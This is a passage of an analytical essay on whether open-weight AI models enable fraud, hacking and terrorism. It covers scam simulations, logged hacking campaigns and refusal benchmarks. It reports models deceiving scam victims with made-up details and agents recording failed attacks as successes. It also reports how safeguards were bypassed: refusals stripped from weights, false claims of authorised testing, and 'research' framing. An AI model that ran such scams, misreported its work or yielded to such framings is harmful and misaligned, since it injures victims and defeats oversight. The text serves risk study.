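The same study tested whether models would run such a scam. Ten models, all available through hosted services, played a seller on a site like Facebook Marketplace who offers a free item and asks the buyer to pay for delivery. The researchers gave the models ordinary instructions and used no tricks to get round safeguards. Of 1,200 conversations, 61 per cent ended with the buyer paying in advance. In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or reasoning showed that it had recognised a scam, which usually stopped the scam. Only one of the four types of buyer could resist, and a seller could get past that one by making things up. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with a guarded buyer, and the buyer paid every time.

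The buyers were also models, and in each conversation the same model played both sides. The 61 per cent figure may therefore reflect how readily models accept false claims. It is good evidence that the models will run the scam, but it does not reliably indicate how many people would pay.

*ScamAgents* (2025) tested models on simulated scam calls. The open-weight Llama 3 70B did best, completing 74 per cent of calls in full. Refusals counted as failures, so the score reflects how often a model refused as well as how skilfully it ran the scam. Refusals would matter less to an operator using a model whose safeguards had been removed.

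Romance scams provide better evidence, because researchers have tested an AI agent on people. In these scams, a criminal spends weeks befriending or courting someone before suggesting a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds and five victims. It found that most of the labour goes into building trust, which is especially easy to automate, and that some compounds already use language models. In an experiment, participants trusted an AI agent significantly more than human partners, and 46 per cent did what the agent asked, against 18 per cent for the humans. Agreeing to a request in a study is much less serious than handing over savings, so these rates may not hold in real scams.

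Voice fraud may need even smaller models. Puri cites an experiment in which people recognised synthetic speech only about 60 per cent of the time. Some of that speech came from models with under 10 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models classed as small.

The losses are harder to measure. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion for business email fraud in 2023, and a survey by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of American adults said that they or someone they knew had encountered an AI voice scam. The FBI's total includes fraud that involved no AI, and someone who receives a convincing call cannot tell which model produced the voice. Neither figure measures how much of the damage open-weight models did, or how much criminals would have done without them.

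For fraud, the case for premise 2 rests on low costs, a promising experiment with human participants, and several simulations. It is stronger than the case that AI propaganda changes elections, because a fraudster needs only a few successes and can count them. But fraudsters also face shortages of marketplace accounts that haven't been banned, phone numbers that people will answer, and bank accounts that can receive the money. A model can multiply a fraudster's conversations by a thousand, but it doesn't give him more bank accounts, and each payment into the same account makes the fraud easier for a bank to notice.

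## Hacking campaigns run with open-weight models

Hacking campaigns have left better evidence of which models were involved than scams or propaganda have. Agents keep logs of their instructions, reasoning and results, and in 2026 several hackers left those logs on servers that anyone could open. This let investigators see how models performed in real intrusions, which test premise 2 better than a simulated network does.

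### The BOSSAI campaign

The most detailed record is *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026. An operator in Taiwan built a network of 12 AI agents, also named BOSSAI, and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Nine of the agents were active during the period Acronis examined, according to *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026).

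Acronis analyzed the operator's server, which at first looked like a badly configured development machine. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that the server held more than 90,000 files. They included the agents' conversations, the operator's commands and tools, and his victims' data, so Acronis could see which kind of model had done each job.

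Some agents built and maintained the servers, some looked for weaknesses, and others tried to exploit them with standard security-testing programs. The agents could not communicate with one another, so the operator passed information between them by hand, often by pasting one agent's report into another agent's input. The campaign was therefore still limited by his time.

He would apparently have preferred commercial models for all of this. They helped him build the system but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several requested proof that the work was legal and refused when he didn't provide it. Chinese open-weight models whose refusals had not been removed also refused, and their replies included lectures on computer crime law. He therefore ran the attacks almost entirely on models with their refusals removed, using hardware he controlled.

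The agents collected data or gained access at about 10 organisations, in Taiwan, Thailand and Mexico. If "hundreds" of targets means at least 200, they succeeded against 5 per cent or less. In Taipei, they took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts, with times and street-level locations. They also found a fire department platform that let anyone view patient data from 2018, including heart readings and ambulance video, without logging in. Acronis's summary describes medical data as stolen, but The Hacker News points out that the detailed account of this platform describes the records only as exposed.

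In Thailand, the operator picked out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions. The agents extracted data from three universities, including an administrator table of 2,563 rows, and confirmed weaknesses at two more. In Mexico, they mostly collected residents' details in bulk. One dataset held about 206,800 phone records with names and addresses, which seems closer to copying a directory than to breaking into a network.

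The stripped models also made many mistakes. Besides the dispatch system and the patient platform, the agents went after five other targets connected with Taiwan's emergency services and got into one, a supplier that had left a default password unchanged. At another, a scanning tool reported a critical flaw that did not exist. More than half of the serious findings from one testing program were false. Agents also recorded failed attacks as successes and produced more text than one person could read. The operator had told them not to bother him, and one agent that found a Honduran military system dropped it as out of scope without asking him.

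### The arrests in Taiwan

On 16 November, Taiwan's authorities announced that they had caught three suspected hackers, two of whom were in detention. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reports that the Investigation Bureau named BOSSAI as the system the suspects used. Acronis had been highly confident that it was dealing with one person. Radar Digital cautions that the suspects have not been shown to be behind every BOSSAI operation, and no court has convicted them, so both accounts may be correct.

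Acronis had found no clear motive and guessed that the hackers wanted money. Prosecutors allege that from April the hackers stole details of emergency calls, especially cardiac arrests, and sold them to funeral businesses that wanted to reach families before their competitors did. According to the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS, the scheme came to light after a funeral operator quarrelled with a bereaved family in September. The Taiwanese news outlet 報新聞 (2026) reports that police then looked for the source of his information by checking unusual connections to the fire service's systems. Police found the hackers through a customer, without help from an AI company.

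The alleged business did not depend on AI either. PTS reports that the funeral operator also bought a radio that could receive the fire service's channels, which let him listen to ambulance dispatches directly. PTS had reported a similar theft from the emergency-call system in Kaohsiung in September 2025. BOSSAI may have made such data cheaper or easier to get, but people were already stealing and selling it.

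### What the refusals achieved

Both sides of the debate can cite this case. The refusals did not stop the operator, because he could download models that would not refuse, and organisations lost data as a result. But the refusals left him relying on stripped models that Acronis describes as less effective and short of computing power, and their mistakes made extra work for him.

Refusals by closed models protect less as open-weight models improve, but they still deter people who give up rather than switch. Suppose a share s of the people refused by closed models switch to stripped open-weight models, and that these people do a fraction q of the damage they would have done if the closed models had complied. The remaining damage is then s × q of what it would have been without refusals. If 60 per cent switch and each does half as much damage, refusals cut the total to 30 per cent. If stripped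 models then become as useful as closed ones, q rises to 1 and the total rises to 60 per cent.

Nobody has measured either number. BOSSAI is one person who switched. Somebody who gave up after the first refusal would have left no attack server for Acronis to find, so s is especially hard to estimate. Even for this operator, q is uncertain, because nobody ran the same attacks with a closed model that didn't refuse. Some of the failures may be due to his hardware or a badly designed harness.

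The closed models also contributed to the campaign by building its infrastructure. This division of work resembles the 2024 experiment in which a capable model did the innocent-looking parts of a job and a weaker one did the rest. BOSSAI therefore shows what stripped models could do inside a system that better models had helped to build, but not that they could have run the campaign alone.

Acronis also points out that the operator never tried forging proof that he had permission. Other attackers did something similar, and it worked.

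### Attackers who stayed with Claude

The security company CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED article on the findings. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, a closed model, along with some DeepSeek models. All four got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. They also used several models to exploit differences in what each would refuse.

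One group, working in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina and apparently stole medical records from at least one. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one agent directing each attack and another carrying it out. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, relying mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. A Russian-speaking group seemed to want money. The fourth group, which worked in Indonesian, was the least skilled and used basic, publicly available harnesses, but compromised several Indonesian government sites and one in Bangladesh.

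These cases weaken the idea that safeguards on closed models push attackers towards open weights. The four groups could have downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, but they mostly used Claude. Keeping open-weight models off the internet would probably have made little difference to them.

They do support premise 2, though, because hardly any of the models were at the frontier. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the groups used no new exploits. They attacked ordinary, preventable weaknesses with the speed and volume that AI allows, and they almost always used older models, which is a common way to save money. By July 2026, AISI had found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in a long simulated attack. If Opus 4.5 was good enough for most of the work in Argentina, a model that anyone could download probably was too, at least with an equally good harness.

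Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, from hacking to scams, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved the more capable Fable or Mythos class. Some misuse of Anthropic's best models may be missing, because the report covers only notable cases that the company detected. Attackers may also have had more trouble getting access to those models. Still, many people evidently found the less capable ones worth using.

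### DeepSeek through its own service

An attacker can use an open-weight model through its developer's online service instead of running the weights himself. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in July 2026 on a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who used DeepSeek this way. He connected it to an open-source harness and gave it orders through Telegram. Because he used the developer's service, the developer could in principle have seen what he was doing and closed his account, just as it could have if it had never published any weights.

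The records cover one long session in May. DeepSeek, apparently acting on a single instruction, picked a known flaw in a program for building AI applications, obtained published attack code, and searched for vulnerable copies of the program. The attack failed because it needed settings that the targets did not have. DeepSeek then surveyed ten families of software and moved on to a more widely used program, with about 25,000 copies exposed in China. It sampled about 100 of them, probed about 40, and found three running vulnerable versions. That attack failed because the relevant pages required a login. The record ends after DeepSeek scanned more than 50 other systems without finding one it could use.

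All 14 of the operator's confirmed successes came from his manual campaigns. He took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems, using other known flaws. Unit 42 counted more than 460 attempted targets across the automated and manual work, but he had deleted a file listing an unknown number of others.

In *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, Poireault (2026) quotes Unit 42's Andy Piazza as saying that AI let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of his campaigns. Unit 42 estimates that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes, but the faster analysis did not lead to any automated break-ins.

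That failure is weak evidence against DeepSeek's ability, however, since the model found only a handful of vulnerable systems to attack. Unit 42 argues that it failed narrowly and would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. This is plausible, and an operator with a cheap model can keep searching for such targets until they find them. But a more capable model might have found another way into the same systems. We cannot tell from the records whether the model's ability or the targets' settings mattered more.

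Unit 42 thinks safeguards on Western models probably led the operator to choose DeepSeek as the most permissive option. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. This looks like a second case of displacement, but from one hosted service to another with weaker controls. The displacement is also less certain than in the BOSSAI case, because the operator used Claude only for connection tests and Unit 42 recovered no conversations with OpenAI's coding agent. Cost or convenience might explain his choice equally well.

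### More attacks from Chinese state groups

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it said DeepSeek's models were generally popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and users can customise them.

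Customisation is an advantage of open weights, so this supports premise 3 more directly than the Unit 42 case does. It is also surprising if cheap labour mainly helps people who could not afford staff, because state groups already had staff and their volume still rose.

But AI may not have caused the increase that followed its adoption. The groups may have received more orders or hired more people, or TeamT5 may have become better at spotting them. They may also have adopted AI because they were already planning to expand. A comparison with similar groups that did not adopt AI would help. Suppose the adopters went from 100 attacks to 220, while the others went from 100 to 180. AI could then account for about 40 of the adopters' 120 extra attacks. The reported figure also counts attacks rather than successes, and a group that doubles its attempts with a less reliable tool may not break into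 any more organisations.

### Volume and depth

The next table compares four of the operations with known models.

| Operator | Models | Targets | Confirmed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI's operator | Stripped local models for attacks, commercial models for support | Hundreds, in 11 countries | Data or access at about 10 organisations |
| Operator in Zhuhai | DeepSeek through its own service | More than 460, including manual attacks | None by AI alone; 14 by hand |
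| Spanish- and English-speaking group | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Health care in Argentina | At least 15 organisations compromised |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and another commercial model | More than 200 | Extensive intrusions at two foreign ministries, and an interior ministry compromised |

Most of this is evidence of volume rather than sophistication. BOSSAI tried a great many targets and got into the few that were left open. Its confirmed thefts mostly came from a website or database that the agents could reach directly from the internet. Such attacks take few steps, so they suit a cheap, unreliable model. Acronis similarly concludes that AI does not necessarily make an attacker more sophisticated but can give one person "significantly greater reach and operational capacity".

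Depth means getting from a first foothold to something valuable inside a defended network. The best evidence for it comes from Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a group it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how the group used ARTEX, an open-source harness meant for security testing, with DeepSeek and another commercial model. In 11 days in October, one ARTEX controller attacked organisations in at least 14 countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely compromise of a third, and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East.

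These intrusions go well beyond BOSSAI's results, and the main model named, DeepSeek, is open-weight. But such espionage groups usually have skilled staff, and this one also used a second, unnamed model, so the intrusions do not show how much DeepSeek could help a beginner. CrowdStrike's phrase "another commercial LLM" also suggests the group may have used DeepSeek as a hosted service. The published accounts include no confirmation of the findings from any government or victim.

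The harness may matter as much as the model. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes another ARTEX campaign, in which an attacker took data from South Korean financial institutions. Bot Mutiny reports that this attacker used Claude agents. If one free harness works with both open-weight and closed models, an attacker who loses access to Claude can switch to an open-weight model without rebuilding the whole system.

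Skill still seems to make a large difference. According to CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026), CrowdStrike found that one experienced hacker had used open-source AI tools to breach three organisations in five days. The campaign improved as he gave it feedback. BOSSAI's operator, by contrast, told his agents to leave him alone, and his campaign had many false reports and at least one missed opportunity.

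Premise 2 therefore holds for attacks on poorly secured organisations, where sub-frontier models have helped people with modest skills to succeed. It is less certain for attacks that go deep into defended networks. Not all the successful campaigns count as mass-coordinated harm. BOSSAI's agents built on one another's work within a single attack, but the theft at a Thai university did not make the theft in Taipei worse. The total damage was mostly the sum of the damage to each victim, as in a fraud ring whose agents work separately. An intelligence service that reads the files of several foreign ministries might learn more by combining them, so Vapor Panda more plausibly passes the separation test.

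### Careless attackers and interested vendors

Investigators could see inside most of these operations because of security mistakes. BOSSAI's operator and all four groups in CrowdStrike's October study left their servers open. Vapor Panda's controller exposed its files intermittently. The operator in Zhuhai was more careful, but his agent started a file server in the wrong folder and made his whole workspace public.

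Such cases are probably unrepresentative. A competent attacker who runs a stripped model on a well-secured private machine will not appear in a report like Acronis's, so the known cases may understate what skilled attackers can do with open-weight models. Exposed servers can, however, reveal the use of any model, while AI companies' own reports are narrower because a company like Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own model, Claude. The servers found in 2026 showed considerable use of Claude and DeepSeek. BOSSAI is the one clear case among them of an attacker running stripped weights on his own hardware.

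The word "open-source" can also mislead, because an open-source tool need not contain an open-weight model. In July 2026, hackers broke into Taiwanese government systems with what the investigating firm, Dream, called open-source AI agents. The American broadcaster KEYT quotes Taiwan's digital ministry as naming OpenClaw, agent software that can work with a closed model. The same doubt applies to the headline figures in the Apereo case. Neither case should count as evidence about open weights unless investigators identify the model.

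Acronis, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and TeamT5 all sell security products or services, and frightening reports help sell them. Unit 42's report recommends several of its owner's products by name. It also says that the significance of its findings "lies in the trajectory rather than the outcome" of any one campaign, which is a forecast. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months, a forecast that can be checked in October 2027.

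The companies' commercial interest gives more reason to doubt their forecasts than the details they report, because both companies included findings that a company trying only to alarm its customers would have left out. Acronis devoted much of its report to hallucinated flaws and missed targets, and Unit 42 said plainly that its automated attacks had failed.

### What would settle the question

A fully logged campaign would be decisive for premise 2 if someone of ordinary skill ran it and a stripped model on private hardware did the work, from the first scan to a serious result at many organisations, such as stealing medical records from dozens of defended hospitals. It would also have to succeed without a closed model building the system or an expert stepping in at the difficult points. BOSSAI comes closest, but commercial models helped, and it mostly reached organisations with weak security.

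Repeated failures could refute the premise, but a single failed campaign could not, because the next operator might have a better model or harness. The premise would look much weaker for hacking if investigators examined twenty servers like BOSSAI's and found that stripped models kept failing against targets that other attackers breached with older tools. Evidence that operators had tried stripped models, given up on them, and gone back to tricking Claude would also count against it.

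Without waiting for more real attacks, researchers could build copies of the kinds of system BOSSAI attacked, add working defences, and compare three attackers with equal time and money: a person with ordinary scanning programs, the same person with a stripped local model, and the same person with a closed model that does not refuse. If the scanning programs alone found as many vulnerable universities as the stripped model did, the model would have saved labour without finding more targets. The gap between the results with the stripped model and the closed one would give a first estimate of q, the fraction of the damage an attacker could still do after a refusal.

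## What changes when anyone can run the model

BOSSAI's operator could fall back on stripped models only because somebody had published the weights. Premise 3, which generalises from cases like his, is that open weights give malicious people lasting, unsupervised use of capable models, and that this lets them do more than they otherwise could. The first claim follows mostly from how publication works. The second is harder to establish because it depends on how many such people there are and what they would have used instead.

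### What the developer gives up

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users, correct every copy or recall it, and an operator benefits from each of these losses. The developer won't notice when one user is holding thousands of similar conversations with strangers, and an operator caught in one campaign can keep using the model for the next. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability and publishes a corrected version, only people who want the correction will install it. An operator can also remove the refusals trained into the weights.

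Sites that distribute models can make a particular model harder to find. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The site has since taken down one marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remain. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports more than 29,000 repositories promoting uncensored models in September. The two counts probably measure different things, since many repositories can hold versions of the same model. Deleting a repository stops new downloads from it but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

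A published model cannot be recalled, but it becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can exploit and fraud victims learn to recognise its tricks. It can also become more useful after release, as people train it further or write better harnesses for it, so tests done beforehand may underestimate it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A company that wrongly passes a closed model can correct the mistake later, but it cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

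Publishing a model's weights removes oversight only for people who run the model themselves or find a host that doesn't monitor use. The operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could still have cut off his access.

### More attackers and fewer records

*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that people who generate sexual abuse images of children favour open models because they can use them offline, on their own devices, where there is little opportunity for moderation. This is evidence that offenders will pick an unsupervised model once it is good enough for their purpose, although this crime is not mass-coordinated harm.

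Open weights may also let small groups do what once took an organisation. Zhang suggests describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Agents can partly replace the first three, since they can write code, explain an unfamiliar subject and do work that would otherwise need staff. They are much less able to replace infrastructure, such as a fraudster's bank accounts, so the harms most likely to grow are those that a shortage of skill or staff had limited.

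Investigators also lose a possible source of evidence. When a suspect has used a closed model, the company may have his account details and conversations, and may have noticed him before the police did. If he ran a stripped model at home, those records exist only on his own machine. They can be very detailed, as BOSSAI's were, but the police must first work out whose machine to seize.

Losing supervision matters less if the supervision was weak. Attackers who can get past a closed model's safeguards, as the groups in CrowdStrike's October study did, gain less from switching to a model without any.

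### An example with numbers

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* argues that capability test results must be converted into risk estimates before they can guide important decisions. For a crime that many people might attempt, a simple risk estimate is the expected number of successes per year, N × a × p, where N is the number of people who would like to commit the crime, a is the share of them who try in a given year, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. All the figures in the next table are hypothetical.

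| Situation | Malicious people | Share who try | Chance of success | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| A weak model helps those who would have tried anyway | 10,000 | 1% | 15% | 15 |
| The weak model also tempts others to try | 10,000 | 2% | 15% | 30 |
| A strong model reaches only 100 of them | 100 | 2% | 60% | 1.2 |

The weak model's uplift is small, raising a person's chance of success by only five percentage points, yet successes triple. Of the 20 extra successes, five come from the original hundred attackers doing better and 15 from the hundred newcomers, who would otherwise have done nothing. An experiment that gave some volunteers a model and others none would measure the five-point uplift but could not detect the newcomers.

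The strong model gives each user ten times the uplift but adds only about one success, because so few people have it. The other 9,900 people would still have about ten successes without it. This is the number-of-actors argument for why a model well below the frontier could do more total damage than a better one that its developer guards.

The argument assumes that every success does the same harm. The strong model would be more dangerous if each success with it did more than about 18 times as much damage as a success with the weak model. That is quite possible in the case GovAI studied, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It is much less likely for fraud.

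Nobody knows N or a for any of these crimes. Download counts are a poor guide, because almost everyone who downloads a model has an innocent purpose, and one person or program can download the same file many times. The share who try may depend on access, since some people would ask a private model for things they would never type into an account in their name.

### Added to what?

Measuring a model's marginal risk means comparing the model with what people could use instead. Zhang warns that these comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. At least four baselines are possible, and the same model can add a great deal of risk relative to one and almost none relative to another.

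| What the person could use instead | What it already provides | What a private open-weight model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Facts and published instructions | Help with applying them, and answers to follow-up questions |
| Human helpers | Judgement and conversation | Volume, without wages or the risk of an informer |
| Existing tools, such as scanning programs | Speed and repetition | Adaptation to each target |
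| Closed models | Usually more ability | Privacy, and no refusals or bans |

A search engine is the natural baseline for judging what a model adds when someone wants to learn how to do something. For fraud or fake public support, human labour is a better baseline, because the criminal already knows what to do but lacks the staff to do it ten thousand times. In these cases, the model adds much more when measured against wages than against a search engine.

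Premise 3 is hardest to defend when open-weight models are compared with closed ones. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Real attackers have used closed models too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Open-weight models add less to the extent that closed models already help attackers.

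If companies make their closed models much harder to misuse, there is reason to expect the marginal risk of open weights to rise. The people those companies turn away would get more value from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, even though that model is unchanged. Open-weight models would then account for a larger share of any remaining harm.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the clearest attempt to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker with strong technical skills and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain a model but not build one as good from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI's researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, and trained it to be as capable as they could make it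 in biology and hacking.

The study compared the result with three open-weight models that were already freely available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also used a version of OpenAI's o3, a better but closed model, that did not refuse requests. This second baseline was a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking a closed model.

On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. The retrained model generally scored highest among the open-weight models, often by a small margin. In further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers judged that releasing the model would add limited net new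 harm, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, as they acknowledge. The finding that gpt-oss was worse than o3 is also less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI was already treating a different closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as having "High" capability in biology, so gpt-oss was below a level that the company's own frontier had already passed. The best open-weight models have also long since overtaken o3, a 2025 model, on general tests. The study tested one release at one time and provides little evidence about later ones.

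The study also estimated only one of the factors in the example above. It measured how much a very capable attacker could get out of the model, which bears on p, but not how many people would use the model or be tempted to misuse it. The researchers chose this focus because they expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. If they are right, the number of amateurs with access matters much less than the number-of-actors argument implies, at least for the worst attacks. They also concentrated on the larger model, whereas a fraudster with an ordinary computer would be more interested in the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

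### Small additions that accumulate

Comparing each new model only with those already available can also miss a large cumulative increase in harmful capability. Suppose the best open-weight model succeeds at some harmful task 10 per cent of the time, and each of the next ten releases improves on the last by two percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what people already have, but by the tenth release the success rate has tripled to 30 per cent.

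If the success rates after successive releases are p₀, p₁, … pₙ, the marginal additions are p₁ − p₀, p₂ − p₁ and so on, which sum to pₙ − p₀. This total can be large even if each addition is small. One of the small improvements may also carry models over a task threshold, making a previously impossible campaign possible, though unreliable. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier releases, the baseline never falls.

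Something like this happened between June and November 2026, when GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in turn. Together they were a large advance in hacking ability, but each could be compared with an open-weight model only a few months older.

A single developer may still be right to reason as OpenAI did. If DeepSeek's model is already on thousands of computers, withholding one that is slightly better prevents little harm and denies its benefits to everyone else. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others. A government considering a rule for all developers would need to compare a world with the whole series of releases to a world without it. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of January 2025, would show how the releases add up, but it would also blame the latest developer for everything its predecessors had released.

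### A benchmark for terrorism

Capability tests like OpenAI's show what a model could do for an attacker who has got past its refusals. Tech Against Terrorism measured how often models agree to help. In a benchmark published in July 2026, it put almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

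The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of responses, they began with a refusal but then supplied the material. Calling a request "research", without changing its technical content, raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

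Among unmodified models, safety did not depend mainly on whether the model was open or closed. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind, and two Mistral models ranked lowest. The sample included only four closed models, so it is weak evidence about closed models in general. Still, the result fits premise 3 reasonably well. Publishing a model does not in itself make it more likely to help terrorists, but it lets other people modify the model so that it is.

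The organisation ran a larger test in the autumn, with more than 130 models. Three in five failed, including every stripped model. Kitson reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a laptop, originally scored 97 out of 100 for safety and about three once stripped. The overall failure rate may sound worse than it is, because the standard was strict. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. A model that gave such answers at random to 1 per cent of requests would have an 87 per cent chance of failing within 200 requests.

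The July benchmark used only single questions in English text and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse Tech Against Terrorism had identified. The organisation regards its figures as a minimum because a real user would rephrase a question after a refusal. But a usable answer does no harm unless someone acts on it, and the benchmark tests help given to an imaginary attacker; it doesn't measure how many real ones there are. The organisation offers to work with developers on such testing, which gives it some stake in the results.

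Its count of real incidents is a little closer to that. By July it had recorded more than 30 public cases of terrorism, extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These links don't show that AI caused the deaths, and some of the attackers would presumably have gone ahead with a search engine. The total also doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, and the New Delhi bombers used a closed one. Cases involving privately run models may be missing, since only the attacker has the record.

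### Do terrorists want such tools?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, is close to the view of the sceptics who expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. It predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it spreads through everyday software, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Hadley thinks a stripped model is just the kind of cheap, simple tool that terrorists prefer, and adds that nobody observes its use, there is no account to trace, and no company can cut it off.

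Kitson reports that the autumn research has so far found no evidence of extremist organisations using models with their safeguards removed, apart from one extremist chatbot. Terrorists have not been slow to adopt AI in general, however. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich in interviews in 2025 and 2026 that they had begun using it years earlier, and she describes it as part of the group's combat and daily operations. If ordinary chatbots already give terrorists most of what they want, they have little reason to use a stripped model. Hadley's argument may therefore prove right only after closed models become harder to misuse.

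The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and transformation also matters less for some harms. A bomb plot needs materials, nerve and secrecy, and a more efficient planner may still lack all of them. But what limits fraud and online harassment is mostly how efficiently the criminal can work. Premise 3 could therefore be true of campaigns that depend on volume, even if the sceptics are entirely right about terrorism.

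### Predictions to check

Events may settle some of this disagreement. In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may occur. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has happened and work backwards to its causes.

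Casper explained part of their thinking in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), an interview with Harvard's newspaper. An attack counts as major if it kills or badly hurts over 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion. Some laws on frontier AI use the same thresholds. He expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

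Stated that briefly, the prediction would be hard to disprove, because almost anyone would call a closed model's safeguards poor after it was used in a successful attack. Testing the prediction would require defining "poorly safeguarded" beforehand, for instance by a model's score on a named benchmark. If the attacker tricked a closed model, the prediction would come true without supporting premise 3. If he used an open-weight model, investigators would still need to find out whether a closed model had refused to help him first, and whether he could have succeeded without either.

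The billion-dollar threshold would also leave out most mass-coordinated harm. According to the FBI, business email fraud cost more than that in 2023 alone, but the losses came from many separate thefts, which would not be considered a terrorist event. Open-weight models could therefore do a great deal of damage even if no major attack ever took place.

### Lone users and campaigns

Much of the evidence about terrorism concerns people acting alone or in small cells. Broekaret and Clarke, who study terrorists' use of AI, point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised and also inspire attackers with no direct tie to them. Technology that makes an attack easier to plan is especially useful to such people, but their unconnected plots do not meet the separation test for mass-coordinated harm.

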